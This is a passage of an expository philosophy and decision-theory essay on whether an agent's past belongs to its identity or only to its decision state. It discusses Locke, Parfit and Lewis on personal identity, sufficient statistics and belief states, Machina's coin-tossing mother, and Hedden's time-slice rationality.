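# Whether an agent's history is part of its identity or only part of its decision state

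## What does it mean for a past to make an agent who it is?

In decision theory and game theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program. Some theorists think an agent's past is part of what makes it the agent it is, so two agents that are alike in every present respect can still be different agents. Others think the past matters to a choice only through its effects on the agent's present state. The disagreement has roots in John Locke's work on personal identity in the 1690s, and it comes up when decision theorists ask how an agent should choose after forgetting something or when a copy of it exists.

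### Two women and one promise

In March Vera promised her friend Tom that she would drive him to hospital on the first Friday in May. Nell made no promises. Nell has since been ill, and the illness happened to leave her brain exactly like Vera's, so she has the same apparent memory of making the promise, the same beliefs about who she is and what Tom needs, and the same respect for keeping one's word. Nobody copied anything from one woman to the other. On Friday morning Tom sends Vera a reminder, which also reaches Nell because he misdialled, and each woman has to choose between the hospital and the beach. The case is far-fetched, but it separates an agent's past from everything that past usually leaves behind in the agent.

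An agent's *history* is the full sequence of what it has observed and done so far. Its *decision state* is everything now in the agent that it uses as input when choosing, such as memories, beliefs and stored commitments. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each possible history or decision state. Vera and Nell have the same decision state and the same policy but different histories, which makes them a *same-state pair*. If *s*(*h*) is the decision state that a history *h* leaves behind, and π is a policy that takes decision states as input, then *s*(*h*) and therefore π(*s*(*h*)) are the same for both women. Either both will drive or both will go to the beach, or, if the policy assigns probabilities, both will drive with the same probability, so nobody could tell from their policy on Friday which of them had promised.

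On the *history view*, an agent's past partly makes it the agent it is, beyond the effects the past has left in it. On this view, Vera is the woman who promised and Nell is someone else, however alike their brains are. On the *state view*, the past matters to choice only through the decision state it has produced, so Vera and Nell should make the same choice.

The history view is about who an agent is, and the state view is about what an agent should do, so they conflict only if we add the premise that what an agent should do depends on which agent it is and not just on the information it has. Promises seem to be a reason to accept this premise, because a promise binds the person who made it. If so, Vera ought to drive Tom and Nell is free to go to the beach, although Nell can't find this out by searching her memory.

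A defender of the state view can accept all of that about obligation and still disagree, because what someone owes is distinct from what it makes sense for her to do given the information she has. As far as Nell can tell, she would be breaking her word by going to the beach. If both women try to follow the rule "drive if you promised", both will drive. The two views therefore disagree about this pair only when "should" means what the agent owes.

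Eric Olson comes close to holding that the past settles who an agent is while something else settles what the agent has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains that Olson thinks each of us is a human animal, which persists for as long as its biological life continues, through infancy and even through a permanent vegetative state. Suppose a surgeon moves someone's cerebrum into another body. The recipient wakes with the donor's memories, plans and character, while the donor's own body lives on without them. Olson's view implies that the donor stayed behind with the original body. Most people's concern would follow the recipient, and Olson replies that practical concern may go with psychological continuity (roughly, the continuation of memories, intentions and character) even where identity does not. Psychological continuity is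 itself a relation to the past, so this is not the state view. But once identity and practical concern are separated, a person can consistently accept the history view about who Vera is and the state view about what she should choose. Some philosophers of rationality go further in that direction and assess each time-slice, an agent as it is at one moment, independently of its earlier and later stages.

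### Two questions that share a word

The word "identity" covers two questions here. One is whether an earlier and a later agent are the same agent, for example whether the woman holding the car keys on Friday is the woman who spoke to Tom in March. Vera is that woman, but on most accounts Nell is not.

The other question is which possible or copied agents count as "me" when I am making a choice. Suppose someone tells both women everything except which of them is which. Their decision states still match. Each now knows that the other will reach the same decision by the same route, and each might sensibly think about Friday as one decision with two results, without believing that they are one person or that both of them promised. Conversely, Vera is the same person as the girl who once took driving lessons, but nothing she decides on Friday is also that girl's decision. Answering the question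 about sameness over time therefore doesn't settle whether a chooser should treat its copies' choices as its own, which is a question for decision theory.

Most of the classical arguments are about what makes an agent the same agent over time. They also matter for choice, because each implies that this sameness depends either on a present mental content or on a past event.

### Memory as a criterion

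Locke says in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that two things in different places at the same time are distinct, however alike they are. By that standard, Vera and Nell are distinct. For persons, he adds that a later person is the same as an earlier one if and only if the later one's consciousness reaches back to the earlier one's thoughts and actions. Readers usually take this to mean that the later person remembers them.

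Locke had a practical reason for the proposal: he thought "person" was a forensic term, used to assign actions and what they deserve. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal identity* gives two of his cases. Someone who now had Socrates' soul would not be Socrates unless he remembered Socrates' actions as his own. If a prince's soul moved into a cobbler's body and took the prince's consciousness with it, the resulting person would be the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince had done.

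Thomas Reid replied in 1785 with the case of the brave officer. In Reid's own wording, which Futility Closet's *Mistaken Identity* (2008) reprints, a boy gets a flogging at school for robbing an orchard, takes a standard from the enemy in his first campaign, and becomes a general in advanced life. When he takes the standard he remembers the flogging. As a general he remembers taking the standard, but he has entirely lost the memory of the flogging. A contradiction follows in four steps:

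1. The officer remembers the boy's flogging, so by Locke's criterion the officer is the boy.
2. The general remembers taking the standard, so the general is the officer.
3. Identity is transitive (if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*), so the general is the boy.
4. The general does not remember the flogging, so by the same criterion the general is not the boy.

Reid concluded that memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*. Later Lockeans instead repaired the criterion. Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as the one between a memory and the remembered experience or between an intention and the later act. Continuity requires only overlapping chains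 of these links, which makes it transitive even though connectedness is not. The general is therefore continuous with the boy through the officer, which removes the contradiction.

The repair also makes part of the general's identity depend on facts outside his present mind. He is the boy because there was once an officer who remembered being the boy, and the general remembers being that officer. A second general with exactly the same mind but no such officer in his past would not be the boy. A Lockean who adopts chains of continuity therefore holds something close to the history view, even though the theory began from what a person can now recall.

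### Butler's circle and Shoemaker's way out

Joseph Butler objected in 1736 that Locke's account is circular, because "consciousness of personal identity presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity". Suppose Vera and Nell both have a vivid impression of having promised. Only Vera remembers promising, and the obvious reason to say so is that only she promised. But then an inquirer has to know who promised before he can tell real memories from apparent ones, so he cannot use memory to define who promised. Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, compares the mistake to defining "red" by saying that if someone knows a thing to be red, it is red.

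Shoemaker responds by weakening the concept of memory until it no longer presupposes identity. Ordinary remembering meets what he calls the previous awareness condition: the person who remembers an event must have been aware of it at the time. Quasi-memory requires only that someone was aware of it. Memory then becomes a special case of quasi-memory, and a theorist can use quasi-memory to define identity without circularity. However, someone who accurately remembers shouting at a meeting cannot be wrong about who shouted, whereas a quasi-rememberer can. Roache (2006) states in *A defence of quasi-memory* that a person can infer from a quasi-memory of doing something that somebody did it, but not that she was the one who did. If Nell learned that such cases occur, she could conclude only that someone promised Tom a lift, and that it was quite possibly her.

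Shoemaker considers two answers to how closely a quasi-memory must be related to the past event. On the weaker answer, its content only has to match some past experience of the event. Nell's impression qualifies because it matches what Vera experienced in March. Shoemaker argues that this kind of quasi-memory would provide almost no knowledge. Someone who quasi-remembered an explosion in New York could not rule out that it happened in an exact duplicate of New York in a remote galaxy, because the impression need not be of a place he has been. Even an impression of a stone rolling down a hill might combine one observer's view of a stone on the upper half of one hill with another observer's view of a different stone on the lower half of another hill.

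On the stronger answer, the past experience must also cause the quasi-memory in the right way. Shoemaker calls the link an "M-type causal chain" and means it to resemble the chain behind ordinary memory as closely as possible, except that it can sometimes link the states of different people. Not every causal chain qualifies. If someone tells a friend about an event, forgets it entirely, and then hears about it from the friend, his knowledge comes from his own experience, but he does not remember the event. Shoemaker does not define the right kind of chain, though he thinks people can recognise it case by case. He holds that where such chains never branch or merge, the mental states they link belong to one person, and causal quasi-memory is memory.

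He also considers a world in which blood stores memories, so that a transfusion gives the patient a few impressions of what the donor did. The patient stays the same person because most of their memories still come from their own past. So a single causal link to a past is not enough for identity, and most of a person's links must trace back to a single history.

A memory theory can therefore mean at least three things by "memory", and the promise case shows how they differ. The table adds two variants of the case. In one, a surgeon gives Nell her apparent memory by copying it from Vera. In the other, a third woman has the same apparent memory in a world where nobody promised Tom anything.

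| Who | Seems to remember promising | Impression matches someone's past experience | Right causal link to that experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nell, by coincidence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nell, by copying | Yes | Yes | Only if copying is a chain of the right kind |
| Third woman | Yes | No | No |

Only the first column describes something present in the agent that a policy can take as input. The other two describe the world before Friday. A memory theory that relies on apparent memory fits easily with the state view. Shoemaker means causal memory, so his theory is a form of the history view, because it allows two agents to be identical in everything they now contain but differ in whose past they have.

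Some philosophers doubt that two people with different pasts could have the same memories. *Further thoughts on memory*, a reply to three critics, gives two reasons for the doubt. Marya Schechtman holds that a memory gets part of its content from its place in a whole psychology, so a transplanted memory loses some of what it was about. The reply defends content externalism, the view that the content of a mental state depends on the subject's relations to her physical and social surroundings. If that is right, Vera's memory is about Tom, while coincidental Nell, who never met him, may have a memory-like state about nobody. Schechtman's point does little to undermine the comparison, because Vera and Nell match in their whole psychology. Externalism is a bigger problem, and a defender of the state view should answer it by counting as input only what can affect how the agent chooses. Nell's lack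 of a past with Tom does not affect how she chooses on Friday.

### Fission

In 1971 Parfit challenged a different assumption, shared by Locke, Butler and Reid, that responsibility and concern for one's own future rest on identity. His argument uses a case from David Wiggins in which a surgeon divides a brain and puts each half in a new body. Both resulting people have the original person's character and seem to remember his life.

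1. A person would survive if a surgeon transplanted his whole brain into another body and the result had his character and apparent memories. Parfit takes this as agreed.
2. People have survived the destruction of half their brain. So a person would also survive if one half went into a new body and the other half perished.
3. Now let both transplants succeed. Either he survives as neither of the two people, or as one of them, or as both.
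4. "Neither" is hard to believe. He stands to each of them in the relation that was good enough for survival in step 2. "How could a double success be a failure?"
5. "One of them" is arbitrary, because the halves are exactly similar and so, at first, are the people.
6. "Both", if it means identity with both, makes two people one. They could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other when they met.
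7. So the original person's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and it is not identity. What matters is therefore not identity.

To examine step 6, Parfit imagines a man in a mathematics exam who can disconnect the hemispheres of his brain at will. The man works on one calculation with each hemisphere, then reunites his mind to write up the better result. It is natural to describe him as one person with a divided mind. Parfit thinks this description loses its point when there are two bodies and the divided mind is never reunited.

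The argument relies most on the principle that if one transplant would preserve what matters, it still does so when a second transplant also succeeds. Parfit compares a man who regards division as death to someone who thinks that taking a drug to double his years would be death. The only difference is that in division the extra years run side by side. Someone who cares about being the only continuer of his life will not find this conclusive. Parfit himself later put the objection forcefully: if nobody alive afterwards will be me, how can that be as good as surviving? He answers that this reaction rests on the belief that identity involves some further fact, beyond bodies, brains and linked mental states. He argues against that belief elsewhere, and division alone does not refute it.

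The conclusion doesn't support the state view, because the relations Parfit treats as central in place of identity still depend on the past. These are psychological connectedness and continuity, and in 1971 he also includes causal continuity. Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, notes that in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) Parfit accepts these relations "with any cause", including abnormal causes such as copying. Even an abnormal cause is a fact about the past. Parfit also extends the idea of quasi-memory to intentions, promises and responsibility, so that a person can be "q-responsible" for what another did. On those terms, if a surgeon had copied Vera's whole mind into Nell, Nell might well owe Tom his lift, even though she is not the woman who promised it. Coincidental Nell would owe him nothing, even though the two Nells could be exactly alike on Friday.

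The same paper touches on who counts as "me" in deliberation. Before the operation, the original person can form intentions that the resulting people will carry out. He might intend to continue his career as one of them and try something new as the other. Parfit notes in a footnote that this works only if the person can tell the two apart in advance and neither is likely to change his mind. Suppose he is torn between duty and desire, and decides that one successor will do his duty while the other does as he likes. The plan fails because the successor with the duty wakes up with the same dilemma and can decide again.

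### Lewis's overlapping persons

David Lewis tried to keep both the importance of psychological continuity and the common-sense belief that identity is what matters. On his account, a case of fission involves two people from the beginning, who share their early stages (brief temporal parts of a person) as two roads may share a stretch before a fork. Lewis compares two relations between stages. The R-relation is psychological continuity and connectedness, and the I-relation links any two stages that belong to a single person. A shared stage before the split bears both relations to the later stages of each person, but the later stages of one person bear neither relation to those of the other. Because the two relations coincide, Lewis concludes that a person can care about continuity and identity together.

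Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, objects that the account secures the survival of the wrong person. In his example, C1 dies soon after the division, while C2 lives on for many years. S2, a later stage of C2, continues the mental life of S, a stage that C1 and C2 share. C1 therefore has the relation that matters, because S is one of his stages. But C1 still dies early, so the common-sense desire that he himself should live is not fulfilled.

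Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answers by asking what C1 could have wanted. S does the thinking for both people, so any desire in it belongs to both, and it cannot contain a self-interested wish on behalf of C1 alone. If the two know they will divide, the closest they can come to the ordinary wish to survive is a plural wish, either weak (let at least one of us survive) or strong (let all of us survive). C2's long life satisfies the weak wish for both of them but not the strong one. Since C2 plainly has what matters, Lewis thinks the weak wish must be the one that counts. He supports this with an example of survival insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which a clinic periodically records a person's mind and plays the latest recording into a fresh body after a fatal accident. Anyone content with that policy has mainly the weak wish.

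Lewis's answer meets Parfit's objection but gives up some of the common sense he set out to protect. He admits that the plural wish is "imperfectly" commonsensical. He also has to extend it to people who expect no division, since their singular wish "let me survive" rests on the false assumption that only one person is thinking it. Parfit adds that, on Lewis's account, an apparently ordinary person counts as two solely because of what happens later. He compares this to the claim that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

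On Lewis's account, C1 and C2 have the same history and the same decision state until the division, yet they are two people. If Lewis is right, a person's past can be at most part of what makes him who he is, which is all that the history view requires. The shared stage, S, also lets us say who counts as "me" without first counting the persons. When S thinks "I'll take the job", Lewis holds, the "I" cannot refer to C1 in C1's thought and C2 in C2's, because they share a single thought, so whatever S decides, it decides for both.

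## Can everything in the past that bears on a choice be written into a present state?

Vera's choice on Friday depended on her past only through *s*(*h*), the decision state left by her history. Whether every choice can work this way depends on how much a state may contain. If it may contain everything, then every choice trivially can. LaValle's *History information states* (2020) defines a state made up of the agent's starting information and the full list of its actions and observations. The agent updates this state by adding its latest action and observation to the list, so any policy over histories is already a policy over states.

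A shorter state can replace the whole history if the policy chooses the same action after every history that leads to that state. Suppose a policy ρ takes whole histories as input, and *s*(*h*) is the state that history *h* leads to. If ρ(*h*) = ρ(*h*′) whenever *s*(*h*) = *s*(*h*′), we can define a policy π over states by setting π(*s*(*h*)) = ρ(*h*), and the agent will act as before. If ρ assigns different actions to two histories that lead to the same state, no policy over those states can reproduce ρ. We therefore need to know how much of its history an agent can discard before its choices get worse.

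### Ten tosses of a coin

Ann watches someone toss a coin of unknown bias ten times, then has to bet on the eleventh toss. If θ is the coin's chance of landing heads, a sequence with *k* heads has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, whatever the order. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, 120 have exactly seven heads. Once Ann knows there were seven heads, each of these 120 sequences has probability 1/120 for every value of θ, so she can learn nothing about the bias from the order.

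A summary of the data is a *sufficient statistic* if, given the summary, the probability of the full data does not depend on the unknown quantity. Here the number of heads, *k*, is sufficient, and it has only 11 possible values. If Ann thought every bias equally likely at the start, her probability of heads on the next toss should be (*k* + 1)/12, which is 2/3 after seven heads. To continue past ten tosses, she also needs to keep the number of tosses, *n*, and her probability becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Each toss adds one to *n*, and each head also adds one to *k*, so she never has to look back at the sequence.

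The count is sufficient only under certain assumptions and for a certain purpose. If the coin wears down with use, seven heads followed by three tails should lead to a different forecast from three tails followed by seven heads. Ann also can't work out from the count whether a friend owes her the £5 he agreed to pay if the third toss landed heads. A state can be sufficient for predicting what will happen but leave out something that affects what the outcome is worth.

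### Belief states

An agent often has to act on facts it can't observe. Suppose a boiler may have a hidden crack. A cracked boiler rattles on 80 per cent of mornings and a sound one on 20 per cent, and the owner starts out thinking the probability of a crack is 50 per cent. A rattle multiplies the odds of a crack by four, and a quiet morning divides them by four. After one rattle, her probability is 80 per cent. After a rattle and a quiet morning, it is back to 50 per cent, whichever came first.

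If a sound boiler has a 10 per cent chance of cracking each night, including the night before the first morning, then the order of the observations matters. The owner's probability that the boiler is cracked is about 58 per cent after a rattle followed by a quiet morning, and about 64 per cent after a quiet morning followed by a rattle. She would miss this difference if she kept only a count of rattles. If she revises her probability daily, she can forget the individual mornings and still have all she needs to decide when to call an engineer.

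Her probability is an example of a *belief state*, which is the agent's probability distribution over the states the environment might be in, given everything the agent has observed and done. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes the general setting, a partially observed Markov decision process. In this setting, the agent may not be able to see the environment's state, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. The agent can use its belief state to work out the expected reward of each action, and can update it one step at a time. The best policy that takes belief states as input does as well as the best policy that takes whole histories.

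### States that an agent can keep without a model

To compute a belief state, an agent has to know how its environment works, and many agents don't. Sinha and Mahajan therefore define an *agent state* more loosely, as anything that the agent keeps and updates by a rule of the form

*z*ₜ₊₁ = φ(*z*ₜ, *y*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ),

where *z* is the agent state, *y* an observation and *a* an action. The agent chooses its action from *z* alone, so an agent state is a decision state together with a rule for revising it. They prove that the agent loses nothing by forgetting the rest of its history if it can do two things from its state and chosen action as well as it could from the full history: work out the expected reward, and predict its own next state.

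Many simple memories fail this test, including one that holds only the last few observations. Sinha and Mahajan show how large the loss can be with an endless row of cells in two colours. In each cell, one of two actions earns a point and moves the agent forward one cell, while the other loses a point and sends the agent back to the start. The right action depends on the cell's position, but the agent sees only the cell's colour, which isn't enough to identify that action. An agent that remembers what it has done knows where it is and earns a point every time. If each reward counts for nine-tenths of the same reward one step earlier, this is worth 10 points. The best fixed rule that uses only the current colour and no randomness repeatedly makes two right moves and then a wrong one, which by their formula is worth about 4. An agent can also earn the full 10 by counting its steps, without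 remembering its whole history.

Whether two agents match also depends on how they update their memories. Wilson (2025), in *On Decision-Making Agents and Higher-Order Causal Processes*, defines a deterministic agent as a policy and a memory-update rule, without reference to the agent's past. Two agents are equivalent if, from any given memory and in any environment, they act alike and form the same new memory. They may still differ in what they would record after actions their policies never choose. By this standard, two agents in the same state will stay matched only if they also update in the same way and go on to observe the same things. Vera and Nell do update alike, since their brains are exactly similar.

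So far *s*(*h*) has been a function, with one decision state for each history. This may not hold if the agent makes random notes. Suppose an agent tosses a coin in private before its first move, writes down "left" or "right" depending on the result, and then always goes that way. If a history covers only the agent's exchanges with its environment, two such agents can have the same history but different decision states.

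In *Private memory confers no advantage*, Alexander proves that the notes make no difference to the behaviour an agent can produce. For any agent with private memory, there is another that reads only the history and produces each possible history with the same probability as the first agent in every environment. The second agent's probability of taking action *a* after history *h* is the first agent's probability of producing *h* followed by *a*, divided by its probability of producing *h*, with the observations held fixed. In the example, the second agent starts by going left or right with equal probability. After a move to the left, the ratio for going left again is 1/2 divided by 1/2, so it always goes left again. An observer who sees only the moves can't tell whether an agent is reading a note or its history. The second agent may need far more computation than the first, and the proof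 does not extend to environments that can simulate the agent.

### The mother who will not toss twice

In all these cases the past matters because it is evidence or because it determines what the agent will do next. What an agent wants can also depend on the past. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but she prefers tossing a fair coin to doing either. She tosses the coin, and the daughter wins. The son asks for another toss. He argues that a minute ago his mother preferred tossing to giving his sister the treat, so she should prefer it now. She refuses because the toss was fair and he lost.

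Expected utility theory values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the only outcomes are "the daughter gets the treat" and "the son gets the treat", the theory cannot represent even the mother's preference for tossing a coin. When both outcomes are worth 1, every gamble between them is also worth 1. Representing her preference takes a formula like 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the daughter's overall chance of getting the treat, which gives 0 for handing it to either child outright and 1 for a fair toss.

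The son's argument relies on a requirement that the economist Peter Hammond built into his defence of expected utility. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* models a decision as a tree with consequences at its tips. At each branch point, the agent makes a choice, a chance event with known probabilities occurs, or the agent learns something about the world. A rule picks out the acceptable options at every choice point. Only consequences matter, so the agent ignores how it reached a choice point and decides as if the rest of the tree were the whole tree.

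After the daughter wins the toss, the rest of the mother's decision tree looks just like the tree she started with. She can give the treat to either child or toss a coin. If she ignores the past, she has to toss again. The same will be true after every toss, whoever wins, so she will never hand over the treat. She will also have abandoned her plan to toss once and accept the result.

Adding one variable to the state is enough to stop this. Let *w* stand for the winner of the first toss, or for "nobody" if there hasn't been one. Giving the treat to *w* is worth 1, and giving it to the other child, or to either child before a toss, is worth 0. The mother can now maximise expected utility. Before the toss, she prefers tossing because it is the only way to get a winner. After her daughter has won, giving her the treat is worth 1 and tossing again is worth 1/2. If the variable recorded only that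 a toss had taken place, and not who won, a second toss would be as good as accepting the first.

| Plan | Daughter's chance | Value by the odds alone, 4*p*(1 − *p*) | Expected utility with *w* recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to the daughter outright | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss once and accept the result | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss, and toss again only if the daughter wins | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
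| Toss, and toss again whoever wins | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two ways of valuing the plans agree about the son's request but not about the last row. A mother who cares only about the odds has no objection to a second toss, provided she would also have held one if her son had won. If she would have, giving the treat to her daughter now makes the daughter's overall chance 3/4, which is worth 0.75, whereas another toss keeps it at 1/2, which is worth 1. Her best choice therefore depends on what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Even a complete record of what she has observed and done may omit this, because the coin never landed that way. Recording the winner avoids this problem because it makes the first toss binding.

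Hammond could accept the variable, and the dispute would then be about what to put at the tips of the decision tree. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* allows the tips to carry consequences such as "the daughter gets the treat after winning it", which make the mother's two choice points different. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* defines consequentialism as evaluating an act only by the possible consequences that the act may induce, and the mother can meet that definition too if breaking the result of a toss counts as a consequence.

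Machina does not need to redescribe them. In a passage that *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes, he replies that arguments like the son's assume consequentialism in Hammond's sense. This is a dynamic version of separability, which people with such preferences reject. Separability means that the value of what happens on one branch doesn't depend on what would have happened on another. The mother rejected it when she first preferred the toss, so an argument that assumes it gives her no new reason to change her mind. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports her with a different argument. If she values an even chance for her children in itself, and not only for the outcomes it may lead to, nobody can show that her choices are irrational by pointing to how they turn out.

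I think Machina has the better of this exchange, at least about the mother.

Following a rule that makes her toss forever can't be necessary for good sense. But this doesn't mean that every past event is a reason for action. Bass notes in *Sunk Costs* that most decision theorists object to treating a past cost as a reason for action apart from expected consequences.

The same repair works well beyond this family. A waiter might get a tip for bringing coffee only if the guest ordered it. He can't tell from the cup in his hand whether a tip is due, but he can if he also keeps track of open orders. *Rewarding Behaviors* gives a general procedure for rewards that depend on the past. The procedure labels each state with a logical formula that records the relevant history, which turns the problem into an ordinary one where rewards depend only on the state. The best policy for the new problem yields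 a best policy for the old one.

### Which histories can a person merge?

In these repairs someone looks at the problem and decides what to record. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, published in July, derives the extra variable from the person's preferences instead. His model has a finite number of periods. In each one the person observes a physical state, such as the condition of the economy, and chooses how much to consume. Her preferences may depend on everything that she has observed and consumed. Two histories of the same length count as equivalent if they meet three conditions:

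1. They end in the same physical state.
2. For every plan for the future, the person is indifferent between following it after one history and following it after the other.
3. If the same consumption and the same next physical state follow both histories, the longer histories are equivalent too.

Equivalent histories merge into a single *preference-augmented state*, which consists of the physical state and whatever else about the past matters to the agent's preferences. Because of the last condition, she can update this state without consulting the history that led to it.

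Habits are one of Haskell's examples. Suppose a person's enjoyment depends on how far her consumption exceeds a habit level, and each period her new level is the average of her old level and what she just consumed. If she starts at a level of 4 and consumes 8 and then 4, her level moves to 6 and then to 5. If she consumes 4 and then 6 instead, it stays at 4 and then moves to 5. Her level ends at 5 either way, so she can forget which of these happened, provided the physical state is also the same. In another example she is learning how the economy works, and the variable she needs is her current probabilities for the rival models.

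Haskell proves that the merged states reproduce the person's original utilities, given six axioms:

- She can rank all combinations of a history and a plan, completely and transitively.
- Her ranking is continuous, so it does not jump when a history or plan changes slightly.
- If one plan's continuation is at least as good as another's whatever happens next, and both involve the same consumption now, it is at least as good now (dynamic consistency).
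- Her ranking in the last period agrees with a final value that the model takes as given.
- She prefers more consumption now to less when her prospects afterwards are equally good.
- How she ranks risky futures doesn't depend on how much she consumes now, so long as those futures remain equally good.

He adds a richness assumption. Roughly, each risky future must be exactly as good as some guaranteed level of future utility, and some plan must deliver that level whatever happens. This is a strong assumption outside a model of consumption, since people often have no plan that would make tomorrow equally good in every case. The continuity assumption is also stronger than usual because it covers changes to the past as well as to plans.

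A mother who judges plans by the odds alone violates the consistency axiom. Suppose that after heads she thinks giving the treat to her daughter is at least as good as giving it to her son. The axiom then makes "daughter either way" at least as good as "son on heads, daughter on tails", but by the odds the first plan is worth 0 and the second 1. If she favours her son after heads, the same conflict arises with "son either way". Haskell's theorem doesn't apply to her unless the terms of the toss become part of the history and she treats them as binding.

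The merged states are also minimal, in a limited sense. Haskell fixes one numerical representation of the person's utilities and compares all the state systems that reproduce it and can be updated step by step. Ignoring states that no history leads to, every such system contains at least the distinctions that his does. He never merges different physical states, even if the person doesn't care about the difference.

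The merged state can contain more than she needs for choosing. Suppose a bereavement lowers the value of every future plan by the same amount. She will make the same choices as she would have without it, but she isn't indifferent between the two pasts, so Haskell's rule doesn't merge them. The merged state can also contain too little. Two histories may be equivalent to her even though only one leaves her with the money for a certain purchase. Haskell therefore assumes that the available options depend only on the merged state, and says that the state must include more information if they don't. With that assumption and some technical conditions on the options, he proves that a policy over merged states can do as well as any policy over full histories.

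### Merged histories and separate agents

For problems that meet these conditions, the state view is right that an agent can choose well from a present state. That doesn't settle whether the merged histories belong to one agent. Two gamblers who have watched different sequences with seven heads should make the same bet, but they are still two people with different histories. When Ann merges 120 sequences, she is deciding only that their differences don't matter for her bet.

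Haskell's theorem could not establish identity in any case, because he assumes it. His histories are different ways one person's life might go from a common starting point, and one set of preferences ranks them all. Wilson's equivalence applies to separate agents, but it classes them by how they work. Vera and Nell could be equivalent in this sense and still be two women, only one of whom spoke to Tom.

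The promise case also shows that "state" is ambiguous. Suppose Vera cares about keeping promises she actually made, not just those she seems to remember. She would then rank a day at the beach after promising below a day at the beach after no promise, so on Haskell's rule the two histories don't merge. Yet the two women have the same decision state. A preference-augmented state can therefore contain a fact that nobody can find in the agent. Haskell's policies take the true history as input, so the person in his model always has access to that fact, but Nell does not.

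### Could any choice count against the state view?

Whenever a critic finds a choice that depends on a part of the past that the state omits, a defender of the state view can add a variable for it. This is always possible because LaValle and Haskell both allow the full history to count as a state. So the claim that every choice depends on some state is true of any agent with a policy over histories, and no choice could refute it. Hammond's requirement likewise rules nothing out if the consequences at the tips may include anything about how the agent got there.

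The state view could be false only if it restricts what a state may contain. One way to do this is to allow only the variables that Haskell's rule produces, since the person's preferences determine them. However, the rule relies on comparisons between pasts, such as whether a given plan would be better after a traumatic history than after a happy one. People can't choose their pasts, so their choices show only how they rank plans after the past they have. Haskell takes the other comparisons as given, so his rule is of little use for testing the two views by observing what agents do.

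The definition of a decision state already contains a more useful restriction, which is that it admits only what is in the agent now. Suppose the mother remembers her daughter winning, and a second mother has exactly the same memory but never tossed a coin. If the variable is "who I remember winning", it has the same value for both, and the state view implies that both should give the treat to the daughter. Someone who thinks that only a real toss can justify favouring one child will disagree about the second mother. The defender can remove the disagreement by using the variable "who actually won", which differs between the two mothers, but this puts the past itself into the state.

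## Do earlier beliefs and choices bind an agent now?

If a decision state contains only what is in the agent now, her past beliefs and decisions can affect her choice only through the traces they have left. Yet people expect one another to change their minds only for a reason, to finish what they start and to carry out their plans. Rules like these are *diachronic*, meaning they concern how an agent's attitudes or acts at one time fit with those at another, while *synchronic* rules concern the agent at a single time.

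The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that all requirements of rationality are synchronic, meaning that they concern an agent at a single time. He describes a physicist, Frank, who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times in one day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, yet physicists at a conference can hold just as many different opinions, and perhaps none of them is irrational. Hedden thinks the difference is that the physicists have different evidence, whereas Frank's stays the same all day. If the physicists had exactly the same evidence, they ought to agree too. So on his view, the contrast doesn't show that a person has to agree with her earlier self any more than with her colleagues.

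His view combines two claims. *Synchronicity* says that the attitudes someone ought to have now don't depend directly on her attitudes at other times, though these may matter indirectly by affecting her present mental state. This is close to the state view, applied to belief. *Impartiality* says that her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

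### Why the present might be enough

Hedden's main argument against rules that tie a person's beliefs to her own earlier beliefs uses a variant of fission. A machine in New York scans a woman, Pre, and vaporises her, while two exact duplicates, Lefty and Righty, appear in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as either of them. Lefty can look at a thermometer and work out what to believe about the weather without settling that dispute. But such a rule applies to her only if she is Pre, so she would have to settle the dispute first.

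A defender of such rules could replace identity with psychological continuity, which both duplicates have with Pre. Hedden replies that continuity comes in degrees, and that it's hard to see how a formula for revising probabilities could account for the degree. He also asks why continuity should matter to what is likely to be true. Both replies concern belief, so someone who thinks that Lefty's past makes her who she is can accept them and add only that who she is doesn't matter to what she should believe when she reads a thermometer.

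Hedden also argues from a mild form of *internalism*, the view that being rational means believing and acting sensibly given one's own perspective. He takes a perspective to consist of present mental states, so a person's past can matter only if it has affected those states. His internalism is mild because it allows knowledge to count as a mental state, as Timothy Williamson holds. If so, Vera may know that she promised while Nell only seems to know it, and the two could have different evidence even though their brains are exactly alike. A defender of the state view can set this difference aside, as with externalism about memory, because it doesn't affect how either woman chooses.

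### Conditionalization and Reflection

The best-known diachronic rule for belief is *Conditionalization*. When someone learns *E* and nothing more, her new probability for any claim *H* should equal her old probability for *H* given *E*:

P₁(*H*) = P₀(*H* | *E*)

The boiler owner who went from 50 to 80 per cent after hearing a rattle was following this rule. Her new probability depended on what she had believed the night before.

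Conditionalization has trouble with forgetting because it lets probabilities change only when someone learns something. Suppose you are certain that you had cereal this morning. Years from now you won't remember, but unless you learn something relevant in the meantime, the rule requires you to stay certain. Hedden calls this crazy. A defender could say that the rule doesn't cover forgetting, but Hedden replies that we would then still need a rule that does.

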